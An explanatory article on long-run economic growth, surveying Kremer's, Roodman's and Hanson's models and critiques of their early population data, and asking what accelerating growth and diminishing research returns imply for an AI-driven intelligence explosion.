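# Accelerating growth and diminishing returns in economic history, and what they imply for a technological singularity

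## What growth rates, doublings and returns to research mean

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period of runaway technological change. In the version that economists and AI researchers now discuss most, the cause would be artificial intelligence (AI) that could take over building better AI. People who argue about the singularity look to economic history for evidence of how fast progress can go and what slows it down. Growth sped up over thousands of years, even though each further advance has taken more and more research.

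World output is the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for price changes. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, found in its short analysis *Historical economic growth trends* that the growth rate of world output rises roughly in line with the size of the world economy. It concluded that extreme increases in growth would be consistent with this history, but noted that growth fell well behind the old trend in the twentieth century and that the acceleration has reversed over the last 50 years.

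Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that keeping up the same pace of progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has taken many more researchers than it used to. They count this as a friction that automated AI research might overcome. The philosopher David Thorstad is more doubtful. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his *Against the singularity hypothesis* cites a finding by Thompson and colleagues that exponential improvement in hardware brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Each doubling of hardware improved performance by about the same amount.

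The evidence for accelerating growth and the evidence for diminishing returns to research could both be accurate. If the number of researchers keeps rising, an economy can grow steadily, or even accelerate, while each advance takes more research effort than the last.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good made the best-known argument for a singularity. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. On his account, people would design only the first of these machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

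Even if the first machine is granted, the repeated improvement that is supposed to follow is doubtful. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote the argument as numbered premises and found that it depends most on what he called the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He also showed how the thesis could fail. In his example, a 10 percent gain in intelligence makes possible only a 5 percent gain in the next machine, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Each machine still designs one better than itself, as Good said it would, but intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above the starting point, so there is no intelligence explosion.

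A computer scientist writing for the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy finds it very plausible that machine design shows diminishing returns like those in computer chess, and puts the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion. Chalmers defends the thesis by arguing that it only has to hold for a while. If a hundred proportionate steps were enough to produce a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse, it would not matter if the next step failed.

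The disputed step concerns returns to research, meaning how much further progress a given amount of research effort brings. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky framed this as a question about the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment", where a mind uses its gains in ability to produce further gains, and left it open. Being more exact requires some vocabulary from the study of growth.

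### Levels, growth rates and doubling times

The level of output is how much an economy produces in a year, and the growth rate is the percentage by which that level rises over the year. In this debate, "acceleration" means a rising growth rate. An economy that produces 100 units and grows by 4 percent adds 4 units. If it later produces 200 units and grows by 3 percent, it adds 6. Growth has slowed because the percentage has dropped, even though the economy adds more units each year than it used to.

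Output per head is total output divided by population, and is the usual measure of average material living standards. The growth rate of total output is roughly the growth rate of population plus the growth rate of output per head. If population and output both double over a century, the world economy has doubled but the average person is no richer. Growth in total output can therefore speed up because population grows faster, and it can slow down because families have fewer children, even if output per head keeps rising at the same rate. AI Impacts could not tell whether the historical acceleration came from the size of the economy or the size of the population. The distinction matters because birth rates fall as countries grow rich.

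Growth rates in this subject range from a small fraction of a percent to many thousands of percent a year, so it is often easier to think in doubling times, meaning how long a quantity takes to double at its current rate. For low rates, the doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the annual percentage, so a quantity growing 2 percent a year doubles in about 35 years. The table below shows three paths an economy could follow after a first doubling that took 100 years.

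| Pattern | Successive doubling times, in years | Years to reach 16 times the starting level |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing | 100, 200, 400, 800 | 1,500 |
| Exponential | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 400 |
| Hyperbolic | 100, 50, 25, 12.5 | 187.5 |

In the slowing case, the economy always grows, but at a falling rate. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes the same amount of time. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as output rises. In formulas fitted to long-run history, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power B, called the acceleration exponent. B = 0 gives exponential growth, and any B above 0 gives hyperbolic growth. The hyperbolic row has B = 1, so the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles.

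The doubling times in that row add up to a finite span. 100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 and so on total 200 years if the series continues forever. Ten doublings take 199.8 years, and at year 200 the formula gives an infinite economy. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes this will literally happen. The formula must stop fitting at some earlier date, as exponential formulas eventually do too, but output could rise by many orders of magnitude before then.

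Doubling times can also keep shortening without adding up to a finite span. For example, the terms of the series 100, 50, 33.3, 25, 20, ... (100 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, ...) shrink for ever, but their sum has no limit. Ord discusses growth of roughly this kind, which outpaces every exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date. Shortening doubling times are therefore not by themselves evidence for a singularity in the mathematical sense.

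The same arithmetic appears in an early model of self-improving AI. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who work on making computers faster and who run on those computers. If the first doubling of speed takes them two years, they then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. This assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. Ord objects that chip-making has needed growing amounts of labour and capital to sustain its doublings.

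### The idea production function

Economists put that objection into an equation, the idea production function, which Ord traces to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. In words: the amount of new technology that research produces in a year depends on how much research goes on and on how much technology already exists. In symbols:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology and dA/dt is how fast it rises. In work on AI, A usually stands for the efficiency of software. If a new training method reaches the same ability with half the computation, A has doubled. R is research effort, and δ (delta) is a constant that measures how productive that effort is.

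λ (lambda) measures duplication. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. Below 1 they get in each other's way or make the same discoveries; with λ = 0.5, it takes four times as many people working at once to double the pace.

β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A makes its effect easier to see, because the left-hand side becomes the growth rate of technology:

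growth rate of A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

If β is 0, a research force of fixed size keeps technology growing at a fixed percentage. If β is 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate that the same force can manage. (β is a property of research and should not be confused with B, which describes the path of growth itself.)

The ratio λ/β, called r, measures the returns to research. It is how many times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. With r = 0.5, cumulative effort has to quadruple for technology to double once. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that when technology and research effort both grow at steady rates, r can be estimated by dividing technology's growth rate by that of research effort. If technology grows 2 percent a year while research effort grows 4 percent, r is 0.5. Ord uses the letter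 r for a different number, the power to which A is raised in a growth equation.

The equation helps explain the puzzle about history. Suppose the earlier table records technology instead of output, and λ and β both equal 1. A fixed research force then produces the slowing row. A force that doubles each time technology doubles produces the exponential row, and one that quadruples each time produces the hyperbolic row. Diminishing returns are equally severe in all three cases, which differ only in how fast the research force grows and why.

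### What diminishing returns do and do not imply

People on both sides tend to conflate the claims that progress is slowing, that each advance takes more research than the last, and that self-improving AI cannot accelerate.

Progress is slowing if the growth rate of A is falling. This can happen without diminishing returns, for instance if governments cut research budgets and R shrinks. If β is above 0, each advance takes more research than the last, but progress need not slow as long as research effort grows fast enough to compensate. Chan and colleagues describe this situation in hardware and agriculture, where a growing number of people have sustained the pace of progress.

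Whether self-improving AI can accelerate depends on what happens once A feeds back into R. Better AI software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, or faster ones, so research effort rises with technology without any need to hire or train people. In Solomonoff's example, suppose each doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the last. The AI researchers are twice as fast after every doubling, so they still finish each one sooner than the one before. The doublings lengthen only if the work more than doubles each time (r below 1, when λ is 1). Evidence that ideas get harder to find therefore bears on Good's argument without refuting it. Learning that β is above 0 is a rather weak clue, because the outcome depends on how large β is. Cunningham and colleagues similarly reject Good's "unquestionably", because an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or something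 else blocks the loop, but they leave the possibility open.

### Recursive self-improvement, takeoff and explosive growth

Writers disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. Ord uses the term very broadly, including cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon stop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that, in this broad sense, some version of it is already happening, citing AI companies' reports that AI speeds up their own research. Others reserve the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Because the meaning varies, Cunningham and colleagues mostly avoid the term and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even when outside inputs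 such as human labour and computing hardware stay fixed.

"Intelligence explosion" has also come to mean different things. Chan and colleagues use it to mean years of advances happening in months or less. Cunningham and colleagues define it as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, which is far more demanding, so someone could reasonably expect the first and dismiss the second.

Takeoff is a looser word for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is fast or slow depending on how much calendar time it takes, with "fast" usually meaning months or less. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), gives exact definitions of two related slang terms. In a "foom", a given percentage improvement in AI software leads to a larger percentage improvement in the research that AI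 then produces, so progress accelerates. In a "fizzle", the percentage improvement in research is smaller than the one in software, so progress slows down.

Explosive growth means growth in total world output of more than 30 percent a year. Shah and colleagues describe it as an acceleration of roughly an order of magnitude, which is consistent with this threshold because world output has lately grown by about 3 percent a year.

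| Doubling time of the economy | Growth in one year |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.8 percent |
| 2.6 years | 30 percent (the threshold for explosive growth) |
| 1 year | 100 percent |
| 1 month | about 410,000 percent (a 4,096-fold increase) |

An economy that doubled every month would double twelve times in a year, which would take three centuries at one doubling every 25 years.

A fast takeoff would not necessarily bring explosive growth. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving its own algorithms but improves much more slowly at the wider range of tasks that make up an economy. The efficiency of AI software could then double every few weeks while world output kept doubling every 25 years.

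## The case that growth accelerated throughout history

One explanation of the long speed-up in growth is that a single process has run since the Stone Age. More people had more ideas, and better ideas let the same land support more people. On this view, farming and factories were both part of an acceleration that began before either of them. The economist Michael Kremer turned this explanation into a testable model in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which combines the claim that more people produce more ideas with the much older claim that technology limits population.

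### The loop between people and ideas

Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions. An invention also helps everyone who hears of it. If one family uses a field, another family can't, but any number of farmers can use a better way of ploughing. Inventing it takes no more work for a million farmers than for ten. Economists call such goods nonrival.

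The older claim comes from Thomas Malthus. When output per head rises above the level at which births and deaths balance, population grows. Because the amount of land is fixed, each extra worker adds less output than the last, so output per head falls back until population stops growing. In a Malthusian economy, a better plough makes people richer for a while, then leaves a larger population at the old standard of living. The larger population has more ideas, which raise output again and let the population grow further.

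Kremer tests the theory mainly on the world as a whole because ideas cross borders, even if they take centuries to spread. The population that matters is everyone who can learn from everyone else, so he doesn't count it against the theory that populous countries have often been poor and have invented little. In his example, Belgium had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but could use technologies that at least as many people had invented.

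### Why the loop gives a hyperbola

Two lines of algebra are enough to get hyperbolic growth from this loop. Let P be population and A the level of technology, with c and g as constants:

P = cA

growth rate of A = gP

The first line is the Malthusian part: technology determines how many people the land can support. The second line is the part about ideas. If P is always a fixed multiple of A, both must grow at the same percentage rate, so the growth rate of P is also gP. Multiplying by P gives the number of people added each year:

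dP/dt = gP²

This is hyperbolic growth with B = 1. Why P reaches infinity is easiest to see from 1/P. By the chain rule, 1/P changes at a rate of −(1/P²) × gP², which is −g. So 1/P falls by the same amount every year and reaches zero on a definite date, when P becomes infinite.

Suppose B is 1 and a population of one billion is growing by 1 percent a year. With P measured in billions, 1/P starts at 1 and falls by 0.01 a year, so it reaches zero after 100 years. For other values of B, the time left is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. At 1 percent growth, that is 200 years if B is 0.5.

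The line about ideas is a strong assumption, because it sets β to 0, meaning that ideas never get harder to find. Kremer relaxes it and still gets hyperbolic growth. If a third of all income goes to land, population in his equations is proportional to the cube of technology, so doubling technology supports eight times as many people. Treating everyone as a potential researcher and using the idea production function gives B = λ − β/3. With λ and β both equal to 1, B is still 2/3. When technology doubles, research becomes half as productive but there are eight times as many people, so technology's growth rate quadruples. Growth can therefore accelerate towards infinity even as ideas get steadily harder to find, provided that rising output keeps increasing the population.

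### The doomsday forecast of 1960

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had fitted a curve of this type to about 2,000 years of world population data in the journal *Science*. Without Kremer's model of technology, they argued that exponential growth describes populations whose members do not affect one another. Two separate populations that each grow by 2 percent a year also grow by 2 percent when counted together, so the growth rate does not depend on size. People copy each other's innovations and compete for the same resources, so their growth rate could depend on their number.

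The curve reached infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. Kremer presumes the date was a joke. As of early October 2026, it is five weeks away, and the population is a little over eight billion. Population growth has been slowing for decades. It peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, and the rate had halved by 2020, according to an essay from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy.

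The failure refutes the extrapolation but not the fit up to 1960, because the earlier population figures still follow the curve as well as before. But the timing of the failure should worry anyone who extends a similar curve today, because population was, if anything, growing faster than the forecast required just before the pattern broke down. If B is 1, a singularity 66 years away implies population growth of about 1.5 percent a year in 1960. Kremer's figures are 1.8 percent for the 1950s and 2.0 percent for the 1960s.

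Kremer's account of the loop suggests why the slowdown happened. Once people were rich enough, they started having fewer children as their incomes rose, so extra output no longer produced extra people. He builds this demographic transition into a fuller version of his model, where faster technological progress eventually outpaces population growth, raises incomes and lowers birth rates. The model is therefore consistent with the slowdown but did not predict it, since Kremer was writing in 1993 and the slowdown was already in his data.

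### A million years of population

Kremer's population series starts with 125,000 people in one million BC. The figures before 10,000 BC come from the ecologist Edward Deevey, those from then until 1900 from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and the later ones mostly from the United Nations. A selection shows the pattern:

| Year | World population, in millions | Average growth until the next date in the series, percent a year |
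|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 |

Kremer tested whether population grew faster when it was larger by regressing its growth rate in each of 37 periods on its size at the start of the period. There would be no such link if technology had advanced at a pace unrelated to population. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points of extra annual growth (standard error 0.03). The fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as it should if the growth rate is proportional to population. When he estimated the exponent from the data, B for population ranged from 0.9 to 1.4, depending on the weighting and on whether the series stopped in 1960.

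In Kremer's simplest regression, population explains 92 percent of the variation in its growth rate, but this result depends largely on a handful of points from the last two centuries, when population and its growth rate were both far higher than ever before. When Kremer gives longer periods more weight, the slope hardly changes, but the share explained drops to 62 percent. The weighted relationship is statistically significant in any sample that runs to 4000 BC or later. Kremer also compares long averages, which smooth over plagues and wars. Population grew by 0.037 percent a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and at twice that rate between AD 1 and 1600. If these figures are right, growth accelerated before the industrial revolution.

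The early population estimates might not be reliable. Nobody counted people in 5000 BC, and the researcher Ben Garfinkel gives little weight to results that depend on such early data. Kremer argues that random errors would work against his prediction that larger populations grow faster. If historians underestimate the population at some date, growth from that date to the next will look too fast, so small populations will appear to grow quickly. This argument doesn't cover systematic errors. For those, Kremer's answer is that McEvedy and Jones, if they had any theory in mind, thought population jumped after big inventions and then levelled off. This is reasonable, but it depends on a guess about what they thought.

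### The land masses that the sea cut off

A time series can't rule out that technology sped up for some other reason and made population grow faster. To test this, Kremer needed isolated populations of different sizes, which the end of the last ice age roughly provided. Around 10,000 BC the ice caps melted, and the rising sea flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. People in these regions lost nearly all contact with each other until after Columbus. If they began with similar technology and population densities, the larger land masses started with more people and should have advanced faster technologically.

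| Region | Land, in millions of square kilometres | People in about 1500 | People per square kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

In 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Old World was the most advanced. The Americas came next, with cities, farming and elaborate calendars, followed by Australia, where people lived by hunting and gathering. By Kremer's account, Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If land area had no effect on technology, the chance of the four inhabited regions ranking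 in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

This is probably the best evidence that population drives technology, because it doesn't rely on estimates of prehistoric growth rates. But it covers only five places, which differed in climate, crops and animals as well as size, and the odds hold only if none of those other differences mattered. The model is also much better at ranking the places than at predicting their population densities. When Kremer sets it to reproduce the Old World's density in 1500, it predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of his estimate of the actual density. Matching the Old World's density also requires population to affect growth more than six times as strongly as it does in his regressions. Kremer attributes part of the gap to differences in land quality, uncertain early population figures, and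 ideas spreading less freely within regions than the model assumes.

### Roodman's model of world output

By the time Kremer published, population had already stopped following the curve, but world output was still growing fast, which is one reason to look at output instead. Roodman (2020) used output in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, arguing that it better reflects a society's capacity to innovate. He also wanted to account properly for chance, which earlier work had handled badly.

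Most earlier studies had drawn a smooth curve through the data and treated the gaps as noise. That misses something important about growth that depends on size. If an epidemic shrinks the economy, it also lowers the growth rate, so the next century starts from a smaller base and grows more slowly. A lucky early invention does the reverse. Shocks therefore build up over time, and two histories that start identically can end up thousands of years apart. Kremer's regressions allow for random errors but not for this compounding within each period, which matters when some periods last ten years and others last thousands. Roodman borrowed a method from finance, where analysts use it to model prices that receive a small random push at every moment. Stripped down, his equation is:

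growth rate of Y = sY^B + δ + random shock

Y is world output, s reflects how much of it people reinvest and how productively, and δ allows for steady decay or growth at a rate that doesn't depend on the size of output. The equation doesn't force growth to accelerate, because B could have come out at zero or below. Roodman also hoped that with chance in the model, an explosion would prove possible but avoidable.

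Roodman's data begin in 10,000 BCE with output of $1.6 billion, which is four million people at a subsistence income of $400 a year in 1990 dollars. They end in 2019 with $73.6 trillion. The population figures before 1900 come from McEvedy and Jones, as Kremer's did, and the income figures come from the economic historian Angus Maddison. For dates before 1500 that Maddison did not cover, Roodman assumed that income per head rose and fell with population. This assumption sometimes gets the direction of change wrong. For example, average income falls slightly in the century of the Black Death, when historians think it rose in Europe. Because the output series largely reflects the population series over most of the twelve thousand years, Roodman's fit is only partly independent of Kremer's.

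The preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which is well above zero. Exponential growth fits the data far worse. The median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 2031 to 2063. In the model, the chance of avoiding an explosion is about 1 in 10^69.

These odds assume that the equation is right, and nearly all the doubt is about that assumption. Changing the data changes the results moderately. Estimates of B range from 0.43 to 0.63, depending on whether the series starts in 10,000 BCE or a million years ago and whether it uses annual or ten-yearly figures after 1950. Two of these alternatives give median explosion dates of 2041 and 2060. Raising or lowering the ancient figures to the limits of their uncertainty moves the median only within the range 2043 to 2050. AI Impacts got a similar B, between 0.5 and 0.75, from a series compiled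 by the economist Bradford DeLong, though that series also relies partly on Kremer's population figures.

If the series starts a million years ago, the fitted model implies a 98 percent chance that humanity would never take off. Roodman suggests that either our ancestors were extremely lucky or the model leaves out something substantial. He thinks the second is surely true, and prefers to start the series after language evolved, when ideas could begin to spread quickly.

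Roodman then tested how well the model would have predicted past output. For each date, he fitted it only to earlier data, simulated many possible futures, and ranked actual output among them. If the model were right, the actual values would be spread evenly across the percentiles. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 came out above the 90th percentile each time, even though the later fits included the earlier high values. In his Open Philanthropy essay, a plain account of the paper, Roodman takes this as a strong sign that nineteenth-century growth broke with what came before. This is a serious problem for the claim that history is one continuous acceleration, and it comes from the most careful attempt to fit such a curve.

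Since 1990, by contrast, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. With B at 0.55 and an explosion 28 years away, the plain curve implies growth of about 6 percent a year in 2019. World output had doubled since 2000, a rate of less than 4 percent a year, so the economy would have to speed up sharply just to get back onto the curve.

Other hyperbolic fits show that the exact dates are unreliable. AI Impacts found that growth between 1300 and 1950 pointed to a singularity in the late twentieth century, which did not happen. Sibani and Rasmussen (2020), in *Human wealth evolution*, fitted eight centuries of output per head with a different feedback, in which wealth pays for better communication and communication makes people more productive. Their fits put the singularity in 2026 for the United Kingdom, 2045 for France and 2023 for Sweden, where it did not occur.

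### What the continuous view implies for AI

People who hold this view conclude from history that growth accelerates when output feeds back into whatever produces output, and that the acceleration stalled when more output stopped leading to more people. They do not expect infinite output in 2047, but AI might restore the feedback. A richer economy can build more computers, and if AI systems on those computers can do the work of people, including inventing things, then more output would again lead to more inventors.

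The Open Philanthropy essay gives an example of growth when output is reinvested in every input, including technology. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment adds one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output grows fourfold, to 4. In the next generation, reinvestment is four times as large and raises each input from 2 to 6, so output grows ninefold, to 36.

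Standard growth models avoid this result by assuming that labour and technology grow at fixed rates regardless of output. Roodman objects that these models produce steady growth because economists build it into them. When he lets every input respond to output, steady growth almost never occurs. Diminishing returns don't easily prevent the acceleration either. In his illustrative economy, growth still tends to explode with β as high as 10, while he estimates a β of about 4 from US data for 1930 to 2015, measuring research effort by spending. But this economy assumes that more output brings more workers, which is not true of rich countries today. So the result applies to the world before the demographic transition, or to one in which machines can replace workers.

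AI Impacts argues that an economy of humans would have trouble doubling much faster than every 10 or 20 years without radical changes in fertility, because raising a person takes that long. Machine intelligence might remove this limit.

Roodman calls AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion, but he also takes the instability of his equations as a warning that growth could reverse. When he adds natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the simulated boom exhausts them and output collapses. He reads the mathematics as evidence that a wide range of futures is possible. He would use it to challenge conventional forecasts of 2 or 3 percent growth, not to replace them.

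The argument for an AI-driven explosion is weakest in its assumption that machines can replace people as inventors. Population data from the Stone Age to 1960 can show what happened when greater output led to more inventors, but not whether computers will fill the same role. The model's date of 2047 does not depend on progress in AI, because the model contains only world output.

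## The case that growth jumped only a few times

Roodman's model underestimated output in the nineteenth century, as one would expect if the industrial revolution began a new kind of growth. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, turned this idea into a model in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised through 2000). In his model, the economy is nearly always in a growth mode, a long period with a roughly constant doubling time, and very rarely jumps to a much faster one.

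### Fitting a sum of exponentials

Hanson starts from DeLong's series for world output. He replaces Deevey's population figures for the time before 10,000 BC, which he considers old speculation, with two newer estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. He then fits a sum of a few exponential curves to the resulting 54 data points.

The growth rate of a sum of exponentials can rise even if each part grows at a constant rate. Suppose a farming economy produces 100 units and doubles every 900 years, while a new industrial sector produces 1 unit and doubles every 15 years. At first, total output grows by about 0.1 percent a year. After a century the two sectors are about the same size and the total grows by more than 2 percent a year, though neither sector's growth rate has changed. Someone who saw only the total would see growth accelerate for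 a hundred years. Later, growth levels off at the industrial sector's rate.

Hanson needs four exponentials to fit the data well, and he can't say what one of them is. It has a doubling time of 58 years and seems to be there only to stretch out the change from farming to industry. He therefore prefers a version with three modes, which combines the output of an old mode, x, with that of a new one, y, as follows:

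(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1, this is an ordinary sum. A larger a makes the change more sudden, and an a close to 0 makes it very gradual. The best fit has a = 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson argues that the change to farming was more sudden because farmers and hunters competed for the same land, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming.

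| Mode | Doubling time, four-term sum | Doubling time, three-mode version | Start of dominance, three-mode version | Doublings of output, three-mode version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Unidentified | 58 years | none | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 so far |

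Both of Hanson's versions have an average error of less than 2 percent. The best-fitting hyperbola has an error of 10 percent and reaches infinity in 2004. But each of his versions has eight adjustable parameters, compared with at most three for a simple hyperbola, so they should fit better whichever account of history is right. His hyperbola also didn't include the random shocks that Roodman later added.

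Recent growth does not fit the three-mode version well. The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years, the doubling time this version gives for industry. Hanson explains this by saying that the change to industry was still under way and would reach its midpoint in 2020. At the midpoint, his formula gives a growth rate halfway between those of farming and industry, about 5.5 percent a year and still rising, which is nearly twice the recent growth rate of world output.

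### Forecasting from two transitions

To forecast the next jump, Hanson assumes that it will resemble earlier ones in how much the doubling time shortens and how much output grows beforehand. He treats the past values as random draws from a fixed distribution. Since output has made only two such jumps, he adds an earlier mode, the growth of animal brains. The largest brains doubled in size about 16 times before the hunting mode began, roughly once every 34 million years.

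In the three-mode version, the past jumps made growth roughly 150 to 240 times faster. If the next jump is similar, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but the precision comes from his choice of model. The four-term sum fits the data almost as well and gives doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, because the unidentified mode splits one large jump into two smaller ones. Hanson's forecasts also changed considerably. In June 1998, he expected a doubling time between one month and four years in *Long-Run Growth Trends*. The abstract of his last version gives "days, not years", but only as something the record "weakly suggests".

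The dates vary even more:

| Assumption about the current mode | If it resembles hunting, farming or the unidentified mode | If it resembles brain growth |
|---|---|---|
| Same growth in output (four-term sum) | 1963, 2032 or 2066 | 2162 |
| Same growth in output (three-mode version) | 1976 or 1996 | 2072 |
| Same number of doublings while dominant (three-mode version) | 2067 or 2075 | 2120 |

Three of these ten dates had passed before Hanson finished the paper. He checked the models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century. The four-term sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold, and it actually grew 37-fold. The three-mode version predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the midpoint of the change to industry in 2060. He therefore concludes that his estimates of timing are less reliable than his estimates of speed.

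This is a test of whether the models can predict growth in a mode that had already begun. Predicting the next mode is much harder. Suppose someone in 1700 had known the doubling times of hunting and farming and expected farming to last for as many doublings as hunting had. They would have forecast the jump for about AD 3200. (They would have done better on speed. If the jump had been as large as the one from brain growth to hunting, the new doubling time would have been about six years.)

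Even if every jump comes from the same distribution, two or three examples can't show how wide it is. The next jump would have an even chance of falling within the range of three earlier ones, and a one in three chance with only two earlier ones. There may also be no next jump, and Hanson accepts that the economy might instead be approaching fundamental limits.

### A jump through the whole economy

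Hanson's theory of why jumps happen matters more than his dates. His simplest explanation is that a faster mode of growth can't work until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. The new mode begins as a small sector growing at its own fast rate, and it changes the world's growth rate only once it makes up a large part of the economy. For instance, people who ate domesticated plants and animals seem to have multiplied at a steady rate for several thousand years before they outnumbered everyone else.

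In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson applies this to AI. He argues that improving one part of a system brings smaller and smaller gains to the whole, so no breakthrough confined to a small sector could cause a jump. Even radical nanotechnology would do little more than make capital cheaper for manufacturing, then less than a tenth of the American economy. By contrast, nearly every activity needs people's time and attention, and wages directly account for about two-thirds of all income in rich countries.

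Hanson therefore suggests that the next jump could come from machines that can do most mental work about as well as a person, but need not be smarter. He thought the most likely way to build them was to scan a human brain and copy it in software. Growth would speed up because factories could make these machines faster than parents can raise children, because the cost of the machines would fall as fast as the cost of computing, and because a growing economy would spend more on improving computers. Hanson finds it unlikely that one machine will improve itself through a series of inventions and take over the world within a week. He expects the speedup to occur across the world economy, with many machines and many owners.

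In the essay, Hanson is less careful with his figures than with his argument. He says growth might become 60 to 250 times faster, so that the economy, which he thought was doubling every 15 years, would double in a week to a month. But dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives three weeks and three months. He also counts nine doublings for hunting, seven for farming and ten so far for industry, and suggests a jump may be overdue. If industry lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, he puts the jump at around 2075. At the present pace of about 25 years per doubling, the six doublings that remained in 2008 would take until about 2158.

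### The figures before 1700

Hanson's model and the hyperbolic models both depend on estimates of early population that may be too poor to decide between them. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) tests the claim that the growth rate of total output rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. As far as he can tell, Kremer's figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

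The later figures are not much better. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane concludes that the pre-1500 numbers in McEvedy and Jones's atlas are little more than guesses for most countries. Errors for single countries might partly cancel out in a world total, but not if the compilers filled the gaps with the same reasoning everywhere.

Other data sets offer little independent support. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that Maddison drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for everything before 1500. DeLong had no early output figures, so he inferred them from older population estimates, using the relationship between population growth and output per head from roughly 1850 to 1950 (Hanson, 2000). So for most of history, Kremer, Roodman and Hanson fitted different curves to the same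 guesses.

A small error in these guesses can create or remove an acceleration. In Kremer's figures, population grows by 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.061 percent a year from then until 1500, which looks like a clear speed-up. If the population in AD 1 was really 255 million, one and a half times his figure, growth slowed from 0.042 to 0.034 percent a year. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who defends continuous acceleration, makes the same point in a comment on Garfinkel's review and thinks the real error could easily be larger. Garfinkel notes that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's current population differed by up to 15 percent.

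### Kremer's regression before the industrial revolution

Garfinkel also took Kremer's figures at face value and tested whether they show steady acceleration. He fitted the same type of equation, but started in 10,000 BC and added the data points one at a time. The estimate of B is not significantly above 0 until the data extend to about 1750. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.5, so the figures are compatible with plain exponential growth (B = 0) but not with B = 1.

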